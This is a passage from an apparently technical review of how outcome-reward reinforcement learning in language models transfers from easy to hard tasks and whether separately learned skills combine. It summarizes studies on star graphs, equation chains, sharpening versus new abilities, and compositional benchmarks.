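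In the second result, no example starts within some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The model's behaviour then stays practically unchanged unless training time grows exponentially with n. Short examples are therefore sufficient and necessary for efficient learning in this setting.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The model has one layer with a simplified form of attention, and training changes only the attention weights, using exact gradients. At the start, the model treats all vertices alike and already prefers forward steps to backward ones. It can write only vertices, and never the same one twice in a row. Its behaviour depends only on the probabilities of moving forward, moving backward and switching, so it can't learn a library of skills. The theorem therefore shows that one procedure can be enough for transfer, but not that a large model, which could learn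 many, learns only one.

### From chains to equations

In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions. They started a single-layer transformer from small random weights and trained its attention and value weights together. On chains of 12 vertices, the model trained on examples of all lengths reached 99.3% accuracy and used chain traversal on 94.2% of test examples. When they trained it only on examples at most four steps from the end, it solved every test example by chain traversal, including those that needed 11 steps.

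They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on a comparable mathematics task. The prompt contains shuffled equations such as x₃ = x₇ + 4, along with the value of one variable and a request for the value of another. The equations form two unconnected groups, like the two chains. They used GRPO and rewarded the correct answer and the required format, but not the intermediate steps.

After training on problems with 1 to 14 steps, the model solved 98.9% of new problems of the same kind. All its correct solutions mentioned only the necessary variables. Another language model examined 100 of these solutions and found that in every one, the trained model had traced the equations back from the requested variable to the known one, then calculated the values in order.

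The next table shows how well models trained on different lengths did on problems with 14 steps.

| Steps in training problems | Correct on 14-step problems | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| 1 to 14 | 95.7% | 97.4% |

The second row clearly shows easy-to-hard transfer, because the model had never trained on a problem with more than nine steps. The first row shows that training problems can also be too short. The theorem doesn't predict this failure, because examples next to the end are enough in the simplified setting.

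### How small gains in reliability add up

A correct procedure still fails if the model makes too many mistakes while running it. Suppose a solution needs n correct steps and each is correct with probability p. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, it succeeds with probability p^n. For 100 steps, the success rate is 0.6% when p is 0.95 and 61% when p is 0.995. If rollouts are sampled in groups of eight, about one group in 20 contains a success at the lower rate, and almost every group does at the higher rate.

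Easy tasks can provide this improvement. At a per-step reliability of 0.95, the model solves a five-step problem 77% of the time, and 87% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures to compare. The model only has to make fewer mistakes in what it already does, without learning separate skills or exploring new alternatives. At a reliability of 0.995, however, only 18% of groups on five-step problems are mixed, so the model improves slowly by training on them. By then, longer problems have begun to produce rewards and can be used for training instead.

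*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to show why small gains matter most when a model is already reliable. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p. This is about 7 steps when p is 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The study also found that the assumptions don't hold exactly in practice, because a model's accuracy changes over a long task and it may correct its own mistakes.

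In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability argument by training models only on single operations and testing them on expressions with two to five operations. They invented four symbol systems for this. In one, the model combines groups of three letters by adding the letters in each position, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB.

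The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Of the longer problems the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% later reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate for this group was 60%. The product of the accuracies on the separate steps also predicted accuracy on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

These results support the argument but leave room for other causes. The success rate could be consistently lower than the product and still correlate strongly with it. The average training reward started near zero and rose sharply, so some of the gain may have come from learning the rules or the answer format. The Llama and Gemma models also got noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered.

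### What reliability leaves unexplained

In other experiments, improving single steps helped much less. Training on single string functions did little to help Yuan and colleagues' model combine them, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found only marginal gains on compound tasks after training on atomic ones.

Motwani and colleagues compared their model's results with the prediction for independent errors. Before training, it solved 82.8% of single mathematics problems, so it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised this only to 39.4%, while continuing the training on two-problem chains raised it to 56.2%. They attribute the shortfall from the prediction to abilities that a single problem doesn't require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.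 The second problem may also be harder than usual because the number carried over from the first is unusual.

The model that Ran-Milo and colleagues trained on one to four steps departs even further from the prediction. It solved more than 98% of problems of that length, so its per-step reliability was at least 99.2%. At the same reliability, it would have solved about 89% of the 14-step problems, but it solved 1.2%. The same calculation for the model trained on up to nine steps predicts about 95%, but it solved 80.6%. Fewer than one in 13 of the first model's answers had the correct format, which occasional arithmetic slips would not explain. Its whole way of responding seems to have broken down on longer problems.

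Training on easy tasks can also make a model reliable at the wrong procedure. One star-graph model learned to check two branches and then answer. Following those steps more reliably doesn't help when the destination is on one of the other eight branches, because the model would need a procedure that checks those too.

The reliability argument therefore needs an explanation of how the model comes to use the right procedure. The theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues gives one, but only for a model that can go wrong in few ways. A language model can go wrong in many more, so the easy tasks must be demanding enough that shortcuts fail.

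Together, the two ideas explain well why the model reached a 65% success rate on the largest star graphs after training only on Degree-5-Path-5, but they don't explain why its reliability carried over to much longer edge lists.

### Whether the ability was there all along

The second rival explanation, which researchers often call sharpening, is that training only makes the model produce its existing good solutions more often. If this is right, a hard task that seems to become solvable through training was already solvable with more attempts.

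Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after outcome-reward training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

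With so many attempts, a model can get some answers right by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME competition, the starting model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

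Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the starting model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. The perplexity was low, and they conclude that the starting model could already have produced these solutions.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison of solved problems. It comes from 16 responses by each model to each of two problems, and an average over all tokens can hide one decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one token that the starting model would choose once in a million attempts. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%, yet the starting model would almost never write the solution.

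By contrast, supervised training on solutions from a stronger model improved results at every number of attempts, so the starting model could learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current training methods. When they increased the rollouts per question in reinforcement learning from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better with many attempts, but the starting model still overtook it. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

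#### Rare or absent

Whether a gain counts as sharpening can depend on the length of the task, because small differences in per-step reliability compound over many steps. Suppose training raises per-step reliability to 0.995 on a 100-step problem. If reliability was 0.95 before training, the model already had a 78% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so the gain looks like sharpening. If it was 0.90, that chance was only 0.7%, and the gain looks like a new ability.

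The star graphs are closer to the second case. When Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model on the largest graphs alone, it received no rewards and hardly changed, so the whole run was in effect a long series of failed attempts by the starting model. A correct solution must have had some tiny probability, as every sequence of tokens does. But if we called the later 65% success rate mere sharpening, the term would cover almost any improvement.

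### When training goes beyond sharpening

Setlur and Kumar argue in a blog post that reinforcement learning largely sharpens the model when training uses tight length limits, a narrow set of problems and rewards only for the final answer. In that setting, the easiest way to increase reward is to find a successful rollout and make it more likely. They call this a "rich-gets-richer" effect, in which responses become shorter and less varied. They suspect that careful prompting could produce many of the same gains.

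Their main evidence is a comparison of outcome rewards with dense rewards, which also score progress at intermediate steps. Outcome-reward training seldom made problems solvable if a supervised model had failed them in 256 attempts, while training with dense rewards made many of them solvable. Intermediate rewards can therefore help a model find solutions it would miss with outcome rewards alone, but only if the intermediate rewards are informative. Prakash and Buvanesh's version of the same approach never produced a correct answer on the hardest star graphs.

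Setlur and Kumar think outcome rewards can go beyond sharpening too, if the model has room to chain abilities such as proposing and checking, as in the *e3* experiments. The trained model then writes long solutions that the starting model would be unlikely to produce.

#### A model with a known education

It is hard to establish what a model could already do when nobody knows exactly what its pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems.

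In the main experiment, the pretraining problems needed between two and ten operations. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning on different ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on, as the sharpening view predicts. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, where the starting model occasionally succeeded, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

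Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". This idea helps to reconcile the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining data cover well, while many studies that report new abilities use artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers. The idea also makes Prakash and Buvanesh's advice to include easier tasks more specific, because the most useful ones are those that the model usually fails but sometimes solves.

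A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed how much the model depends on its pretraining. The experiment used the same kinds of calculation in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining included calculations of all lengths in one setting, but only two-operation calculations in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its ability to longer problems in that setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning needed some basic knowledge from pretraining to build on, but a small amount was enough.

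The models were tiny, and every problem used the same arithmetic operations. The models could have solved 20-operation problems by recombining skills or by running one reliable procedure for longer, so the study provides better evidence about the sharpening view than about which of the other explanations is right.

### Newer results on both sides

Studies from 2026 mostly find both gains and losses. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems that had not been solved in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. The declines in ordinary training may therefore come partly from continuing to train on problems the model already solves, rather than from an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

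*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the starting model rarely solves. With a limited number of rollouts, training can settle on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. Accuracy on problems the starting model never solves can hardly fall. This matters for easy-to-hard transfer because Zhang and colleagues found the rarely solved problems most useful for training.

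Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, at 13 points during reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret the high pass@256 as a sign that the model already had the knowledge, although an increase in pass@256 usually counts as evidence that a model can solve more problems. The increase is very small, about three of the 128 problems tested.

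Their more interesting evidence comes from planting arithmetic mistakes in solutions and training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the model's internal activations. A probe scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. For one kind of mistake, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout the model's training, with no clear trend. Other probes, trained to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the intermediate steps.

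Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output more than its internal representation of arithmetic errors. This is reasonable for their task, but the model already solved most of the problems before training and improved only slightly. Even with a stable representation of errors, a model could detect mistakes equally well before and after training and still learn to go back and correct them.

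### A procedure can also be a skill

A defender of the skill explanation can reply that chain traversal is itself a skill. The model learns it in some tasks and reuses it in others, so it meets the broad definition, and it works like an option. The method that Qwen learned for the equations could even count as two skills, tracing the equations back and then calculating forward. If chain traversal is a skill, the theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues explains how outcome rewards teach it, and greater reliability explains why it works on longer tasks.

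The reply removes much of the disagreement, but the explanations still lead to different predictions about new tasks. If the model has learned only one procedure, it should improve on longer versions of the same task, but not on tasks that need parts of the procedure in a different order. If it has learned separate skills, it should improve on both. For example, researchers could ask the equation model to list every variable that depends on a given one, which requires following the same equations in the opposite direction, without calculating anything. If the model could do this after training on the original task alone, but not before, that would favour separate skills.

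The sharpening view instead predicts that better sampling from the starting model should produce the same gains without training. Bangera and Gupta cite work by Karan and Du that did this on reasoning benchmarks by resampling responses according to their likelihood under the starting model. One could apply the same method to the untrained star-graph model. If it solved anything like 65% of the Degree-10-Path-10 graphs, the easier graphs would have taught the model little it couldn't already do, but if it still solved none, the transfer would be hard to explain as sharpening.

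## Whether skills learned apart combine on harder tasks

If easy tasks teach separate, reusable skills, a model that has learned two such skills should be able to combine them on a harder task. Several research groups have tested this by teaching models skills separately and then giving them tasks that need more than one.

### Single operations and chains of operations

The most direct comparison is in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Yu He, Yingxi Li and colleagues. They describe each task as a dependency graph in which each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second needs the result of the first.

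One example is a binary search tree, which stores smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right. The model starts with an empty tree, inserts 5, 2 and 8, deletes 2, and inserts 3. The finished tree has 5 at the top, 3 on its left and 8 on its right. The graph for this task is a chain of five nodes that uses two skills, inserting and deleting, and each step needs the tree from the previous step.

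The framework has three levels of composition:

- In a single-skill chain, the model repeats one skill, for example in a series of insertions.
- In a multi-skill chain, as in the example, the model also has to pass the result of one skill to a different one.
- In a branch-merge graph, the model works on several branches separately and then combines their results.

In the branch-merge task, the model builds a segment tree. It splits a list of numbers in half and keeps splitting the halves until only single numbers remain. It then computes a summary of each part, such as its sum, from the summaries of that part's two halves. By the time the model finishes one half, the summary of the other may be far back in the text.

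An atomic task uses a skill once. Given the list 1, 2, 3, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A compound task applies more operations to the result. Deleting the item at position 0 gives 2, 4, 3, and inserting 5 at position 1 then gives 2, 5, 4, 3. The reward depends only on the final list.

He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, using GRPO for 30 updates each. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. Length means the size of the initial data structure and, for compound tasks, the number of operations.

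| Compound test tasks | After atomic training | After compound training |
|---|---|---|
| One skill repeated | Marginally better than before | Clearly better |
| Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or no better | Clearly better |
| Branching and merging | Little better, and soon near zero as length grows | Much better, but falls steeply with length |

The copy trained on compound tasks improved on atomic tasks about as much as the copy trained on atomic tasks, which improved little on compound tasks. He and colleagues call this the decomposed-to-composed asymmetry. They found the same pattern in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested on mixed insertions and deletions.

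The comparison is somewhat uneven. Each compound problem in training contained five to ten operations, so the compound copy practised several times as many operations in the same number of updates. The atomic copy may also have had little to learn from. On the branching task, all the models scored near the maximum on the atomic tasks. At an accuracy of 98%, fewer than one in ten groups of five rollouts contains a failure, and the other groups have zero advantages.

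The branching result is therefore clear evidence that a model can have all the atomic skills and still fail at a task that combines them. It is weaker evidence about what a model that hadn't yet mastered those skills could learn from atomic training.

#### Compounding errors and unfamiliar situations

He and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to two effects. The first is that errors compound, as described in the reliability calculation. The second is coverage shift, in which a compound task puts the model in situations (the skills ready for use and the inputs they would receive) that were rare or absent in atomic training.

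They prove that

chance of failing the compound task ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on atomic tasks. To find C, take the expected number of times a situation occurs in a correct solution of the compound task and divide it by that situation's share of the atomic training data. C is the largest such ratio over all situations. For a task with T steps, C is at least T, and equals T only if the atomic data contain every situation in the same proportions as the compound task.

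With 20 steps, perfectly matched data and an atomic error rate of 1%, the chance of failing the compound task is at most 20%. Suppose that ten of the 20 steps come just after a switch between skills, but such situations make up only 5% of the atomic data. A model that fails in 20% of these situations and makes no other errors still has an atomic error rate of 1%. But if its errors are independent, it fails the compound task 89% of the time.

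The training problems probably contained such a shift. Atomic and compound array problems of length 10 both start with ten numbers, but when a compound problem contains only insertions, the last one is into a list of 19. The atomic copy was never trained to insert into a list that long.

The branching task is worse still, because the theorem gives no guarantee for it, even if the model is perfect on atomic tasks. Two branches can be ready at the same time, and the model then has to choose between them, which it never has to do in an atomic task.

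Transfer from compound tasks to atomic ones is easier than the reverse because every compound task starts with a single step. If a mistake at that step always spoils the answer, a model that solves 70% of compound tasks must get at least 70% of first steps right. This guarantees good performance only on atomic tasks that resemble first steps.

The theorem gives an upper limit, so it shows that failure is possible but not that it will happen. It also assumes that a model makes as many errors on a step in isolation as on the same step inside a longer problem, which He and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. The assumption leaves out cases like the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which the model often ignored the composition altogether.

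#### Limits of compound training

Compound training also has limits. Training on search trees gave only small gains on k-d trees, which store two-dimensional points and divide them along one dimension at a time. Training directly on k-d trees worked much better. The gains were also modest when He and colleagues presented familiar tree problems as stories about patients booking appointments.

A pilot study tested for the same asymmetry in tool use, where a model turns a request into calls to computer functions. One training set had 300 atomic requests, which needed one call each, and the other had 300 compound requests, which needed several, such as looking up the weather in different cities. Training on atomic requests again transferred poorly to compound ones, while training on compound requests worked for both.

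However, these calls usually don't depend on one another's results, so they aren't compound tasks in the same sense as the chains. A model rewarded only for single calls may just have learned to stop after one. The pilot study provides useful evidence about training data for tool use, but little about whether a model can pass a result from one skill to the next.

### Mathematical skills that don't simply add up

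The data-structure tasks state which operation comes next, but in mathematics the model usually has to work out how two methods fit together. Yiyou Sun and colleagues tested whether models can do this in *OMEGA*, a benchmark that generates problems from 40 templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems in each setting.

In the composition tests, the model practised two skills separately and then faced problems that needed both. Training often improved the separate skills a great deal. For example, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. In most settings, accuracy on the combined problems improved little or not at all, with gains of about six points at most.

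Sun and colleagues conclude that models which master two skills separately still fail to integrate them. But the model hadn't mastered pattern matching, where it improved only from 6% to 22%. It would usually fail a combined problem that depends on this skill, even if it combined the skills perfectly.

Some combinations also require more than the two skills. In one setting, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of these polynomials:

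f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found the real roots of both polynomials would get 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, and might conclude that the polynomials have nothing in common. The model needs to factorize the polynomials or adapt the method for integers, and neither training task teaches this directly. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance in this setting.

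Sun and colleagues chose combinations that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other, so their results don't contradict the idea that models can chain skills. In the two settings with the largest gains, accuracy on the combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill in the training data with a related one reduced the gain considerably, and replacing both often cancelled or reversed it. Training on separate skills can thus help with a combination, but only if they are the skills it requires.

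The model transferred much better to harder versions of the same problem. After training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle, it improved by 61 points on those levels and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, it improved by 31 points on the levels it trained on and by only 8 on harder ones. These results fit the view that the model learns one procedure and runs it for longer on harder problems, but that view doesn't explain why transfer was weaker in geometry.

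### From unsolved puzzles to bouncing balls

*RL Grokking Recipe*, a later study by many of the same researchers, reached a more favourable result with programming tasks. Its benchmark, DELTA, tests whether a model can learn tasks it never solves at first and whether it can then use what it learned elsewhere.

#### Learning a task with no initial successes

For the first question, they invented a programming language for Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player sorts robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. A program can remove the colour at the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot if and only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

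Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was below about 0.02%. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. When they continued training from there with the all-or-nothing reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose abruptly to almost 100%. At 768 rollouts per update, the model wrote about 350,000 programs before that rise.

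The model learned mostly from outcome rewards, but partial credit first got it to the point where it could occasionally earn them. Partial credit isn't always enough. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose slightly, but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but as with the star graphs, they helped only if they had the right content, in this case a resemblance to the target. The researchers trained the model on three basic families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One required the program to recognize repeated colour patterns, and the model trained on it went on to master the target puzzles almost completely. The other required the program to read the colours as binary digits and compare numbers, and the model trained on it made little progress on the target.

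#### Transfer to new simulations

To study transfer, Sun and colleagues had the model write programs that simulate balls and other objects bouncing inside boxes. A program counts as correct only if it gives the right positions in every test. The training set contained 1,000 basic problems for each of six features: rotating objects, rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity, several boxes and several objects. Training accuracy stayed near zero for about 200 updates and then jumped to 70%.

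| Test problems | Fully solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two features combined | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion | Near zero |

Combining features seems to have added almost no difficulty for the model. If it handles each feature correctly 70–85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should solve between 49% and 72% of the combined problems, and the actual results fall within this range. Sun and colleagues argue that the results differ from those in *OMEGA* because combining two program features mainly means putting two pieces of code together, while combining two mathematical methods can require a new idea.

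Each of the six training tasks also required several skills. Even the simplest simulation has to move an object, detect when it hits a wall, work out how it rebounds and repeat this in small time steps. The model therefore practised combining skills in every task, though not in the particular combinations in the test.

Sun and colleagues take the near-zero results on new kinds of motion as a sign that the model couldn't find a different approach, but the results aren't clear evidence of that. The new motions included paths that repeat perfectly, such as an object bouncing straight up and down, which a fully correct simulator would reproduce without any new approach. The failures could also come from special cases that the programs handled badly, such as a collision exactly at a corner. The corresponding tests in *OMEGA* more clearly suggest that models fail to find new approaches. Familiar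 methods became impractical in those tests, and accuracy remained low and often zero after training. On matrix problems that the untrained model already solved 70% of the time, accuracy fell by 30 points.

### Skills that work only with familiar partners

A model can also perform two operations reliably and still fail to combine them because of how it stores each one. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines this with soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned vectors placed before a model's input. Each skill was a block of 20 vectors, and the model itself stayed frozen. The blocks were trained on supervised examples, not with reinforcement learning.

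Some of the skills transform a string of digits. Shifting 26647378 one place to the left, with the first digit moving to the end, gives 66473782. Swapping the digits in each pair then gives 66747328. To combine the two skills in one call, the researchers placed both skills' blocks before the digits and asked only for the final answer. Alternatively, they ran the model twice, using the first result as the second input.

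They tried this with four models on digits and three on editing records. Every model's average accuracy was at most 7.6% with one call and between 88.2% and 100% with two.

Some of the failures came from the layout alone. The researchers inserted a gap of 20 positions between the block and the digits, without adding any text, and this almost completely suppressed 63 of the 66 trained skills they tested. Training the blocks with random material in between made them more robust, but on two of the models a second skill still disrupted the first far more often than a random block of the same size did.

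A skill trained next to a particular partner combined well with that partner, but mostly failed to combine with a separately trained block for the same operation. On two Qwen models, typical accuracy on combinations was 98.0% and 95.3% with the original partner. It fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers substituted the separately trained blocks, even though each of these achieved at least 90% on its own.

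These results apply only indirectly to models trained by reinforcement learning. A soft prompt can't change how the model combines instructions, and the model in these experiments had no room to write down the result of the first operation. A reasoning model can write it down, so it is closer to the two-call version, but it has to use the result itself instead of having a program extract it and pass it on. The study shows how much a written intermediate result can help, and that success on each skill separately is poor evidence that a model can combine them.

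### Training on joined problems

Practice with joined problems can also improve performance on ordinary ones. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made harder training data by linking existing mathematics problems, much as Motwani and colleagues did with grade-school problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The sum is 7, and the combined problem labels it X. The number 1 in the second problem is then replaced with Y, defined as 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to find the value of Y, but only the second answer earns a reward.

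Pairing problems was meant to make them hard enough to learn from. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 ordinary problems soon solved about 75% of them in every rollout, which left only about 3,000 to learn from. In a test with another model, pairing reduced the share of problems the model solved in every rollout from 81.5% to 41.4%.

The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks of ordinary, unlinked mathematics problems.

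| Qwen3 base model | Trained on single problems | Trained on 12,000 pairs | Trained on 199,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16.6% | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 21.6% | 23.9% |
| 14B | 25.7% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
| 30B-A3B | 15.5% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The gains with the full set of pairs range from 3.6 to 14.3 points. The largest gain, from the 30-billion-parameter model, is the least trustworthy because that model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model after ordinary training, which suggests that its ordinary training run went badly. A curriculum helped further. The smallest model reached 23.5% after training on single problems and then pairs, and 26.3% after a further stage with groups of three, although the extra stages may also have given it more training.

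These results support training on joined problems, but they don't show that the models learned a skill of joining them. Pairs also provide more groups of attempts with both successes and failures, and other problems of suitable difficulty might have helped as much. The larger number of problems can't fully explain the gain, because training on only 12,000 pairs also produced one.

Older language benchmarks test new combinations more cleanly because their designers control which combinations appear in training. In SCAN, for example, a model translates "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. Training covers every word and rule in the command, but not that combination. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) uses four such benchmarks to compare supervised training with supervised training followed by GRPO.

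GRPO with a reward only for exactly correct answers improved results in all eight test settings, for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most gains were small, between 0.3 and 4.3 points. The largest gain was on SCAN commands that require longer outputs than those in training, where Llama's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 18.5%. A more detailed reward, which gave separate credit for the right parts and the right structure, was not consistently better.

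Supervised models often made mistakes by repeating combinations that were common in training, and GRPO reduced this bias. But GRPO's advantage mostly disappeared when the models had several attempts per problem, so the supervised models could already produce many of the correct combinations. Fu and Liu also found reinforcement learning unstable without supervised training first. Their training data contained many combinations from the start, so the study shows that outcome rewards can help a model combine parts more reliably, but not that they can teach it to combine parts it has only seen separately.

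### Practice in joining steps

Many of these results fit the rule that a model can combine skills if its training has also given it practice in joining steps. Models trained on single string functions or single data-structure operations got no such practice, and they mostly failed on chains. Models trained on the bouncing-ball programs or on Cheng and colleagues' multi-step factual questions did get it, and they handled new combinations much better.

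A result from Xu and colleagues also fits. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems. The further-trained version scored 2.3 points higher on single problems and 6.6 points higher on pairs. If a pair were two such problems, each with the same independent chance of success, the gain on single problems could raise accuracy on pairs by at most 4.6 points. So training on ordinary problems, which usually take several steps, may also have improved the model's ability to combine problems. The gap between 4.6 and 6.6 points is small, though, and the model may have improved more on the problems that came first in the pairs.

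Wang, Li and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented symbol systems, and the models then solved many longer expressions. This seems to be a counterexample, but the models may have practiced combining operations before reinforcement learning. Pretraining had probably shown them many arithmetic expressions solved by working out one part and substituting the result, and they could have applied this method to the new symbols.

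This defence is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to test, since pretraining could explain almost any success. Small models trained from scratch on known data, like those of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, would allow a better test. Researchers could include chains of operations in one model's pretraining data, leave them out of another's, and give both models the same reinforcement learning on single operations.

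Practice in combining skills isn't always enough, either. Many of the training problems in *OMEGA* took several steps, yet the model couldn't combine two methods when the combination needed a new idea. In the soft-prompt experiments, practice in combining with one partner did little to help with another partner that performed the same operation.

The rule also weakens the skill explanation. In the simplest form of that explanation, a model learns skills on easy tasks and only has to use them together on a hard one. If combining skills needs its own practice, the easy tasks have to be complex enough to include some of that practice, and exercises in separate skills won't provide it. We then can't predict whether a model can solve a task just from knowing that it has the skills the task needs.

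The benefit of learning to combine skills depends on how general that ability is. The 25 functions in the string experiment form 625 ordered pairs, counting each function followed by itself. Reusable functions would be of little benefit if a model had to practise every pair, but practice with a few pairs could be enough for all of them if the model can learn a general habit of carrying one result into the next step. The experiment supports the second possibility, since practice in combining some functions helped the model combine others it had only learned separately.

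Researchers could test this more directly by leaving one of the data structures, such as heaps, out of the compound training. For heaps, they would train the model only on single operations, then test it on chains of them. Good results would show that the ability to combine operations carries over to new skills.

They would also need a measure of joining that doesn't depend on the final answer. Otherwise, a defender of the skill explanation could attribute every failure to the model lacking the skill of joining. One possible measure is how often the model writes down the result of one step and then uses it in the next, even if the result is wrong.

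Star graphs allow a similar test. Training on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which require the model to follow long branches and check several of them, helped it solve the hardest graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh never taught these two abilities separately and then tested them together. Degree-2-Path-11 graphs would mainly give practice in following long branches, and Degree-10-Path-3 graphs in checking many branches. Both have 20 edges, as many as Degree-5-Path-5, so the length of the edge list couldn't explain a difference in results.

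If a model trained on a mixture of these two sizes could solve Degree-10-Path-10 graphs, it would have combined skills it had learned apart. The researchers would have to check that it searched the short branches, because it could also find the answer by looking up the only edge that contains the destination. If training on the mixture failed but training on Degree-5-Path-5 still worked, the easier graphs would seem more likely to teach a complete search procedure than a set of separate parts.

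## Whether learned behaviour divides into discrete units

Asking whether easy graphs teach a whole search procedure or a set of parts makes sense only if the model's behaviour has parts. Proponents of the skill explanation usually assume that it does. A rival view is that training shifts many tendencies a little at once, and that "skills" are names people give to stretches of the resulting text.

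Prakash and Buvanesh define skills as correlated actions. This definition is compatible with both views, because correlation is a matter of degree. They don't specify how reliably a model must continue a routine for it to count as a unit rather than a loose habit.

### What discreteness would require

Behaviour that divides into discrete units should meet three requirements. Following a branch in a star graph is a convenient example.

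- Each unit has a stable beginning and end. Following a branch would start with an edge from the centre and stop at the tip, and different ways of dividing the text would put the boundaries in the same places.
- The model reuses the same unit in different tasks. Success in both tasks isn't enough, because the model could solve them in different ways.
- One unit can change while the others stay the same. A model that became worse at following edges, for instance, would still try the branches in the same order.

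If behaviour is graded, the boundaries should move when the labelling method changes, and the number of skills should depend on how finely someone divides the text. Trying to change one behaviour should also affect others. Mixed cases are also possible. A model's text could fall into clear routines even if no separate group of weights produces each one, so studying the text and studying the model's internals could lead to different conclusions.

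### Counting skills in written solutions

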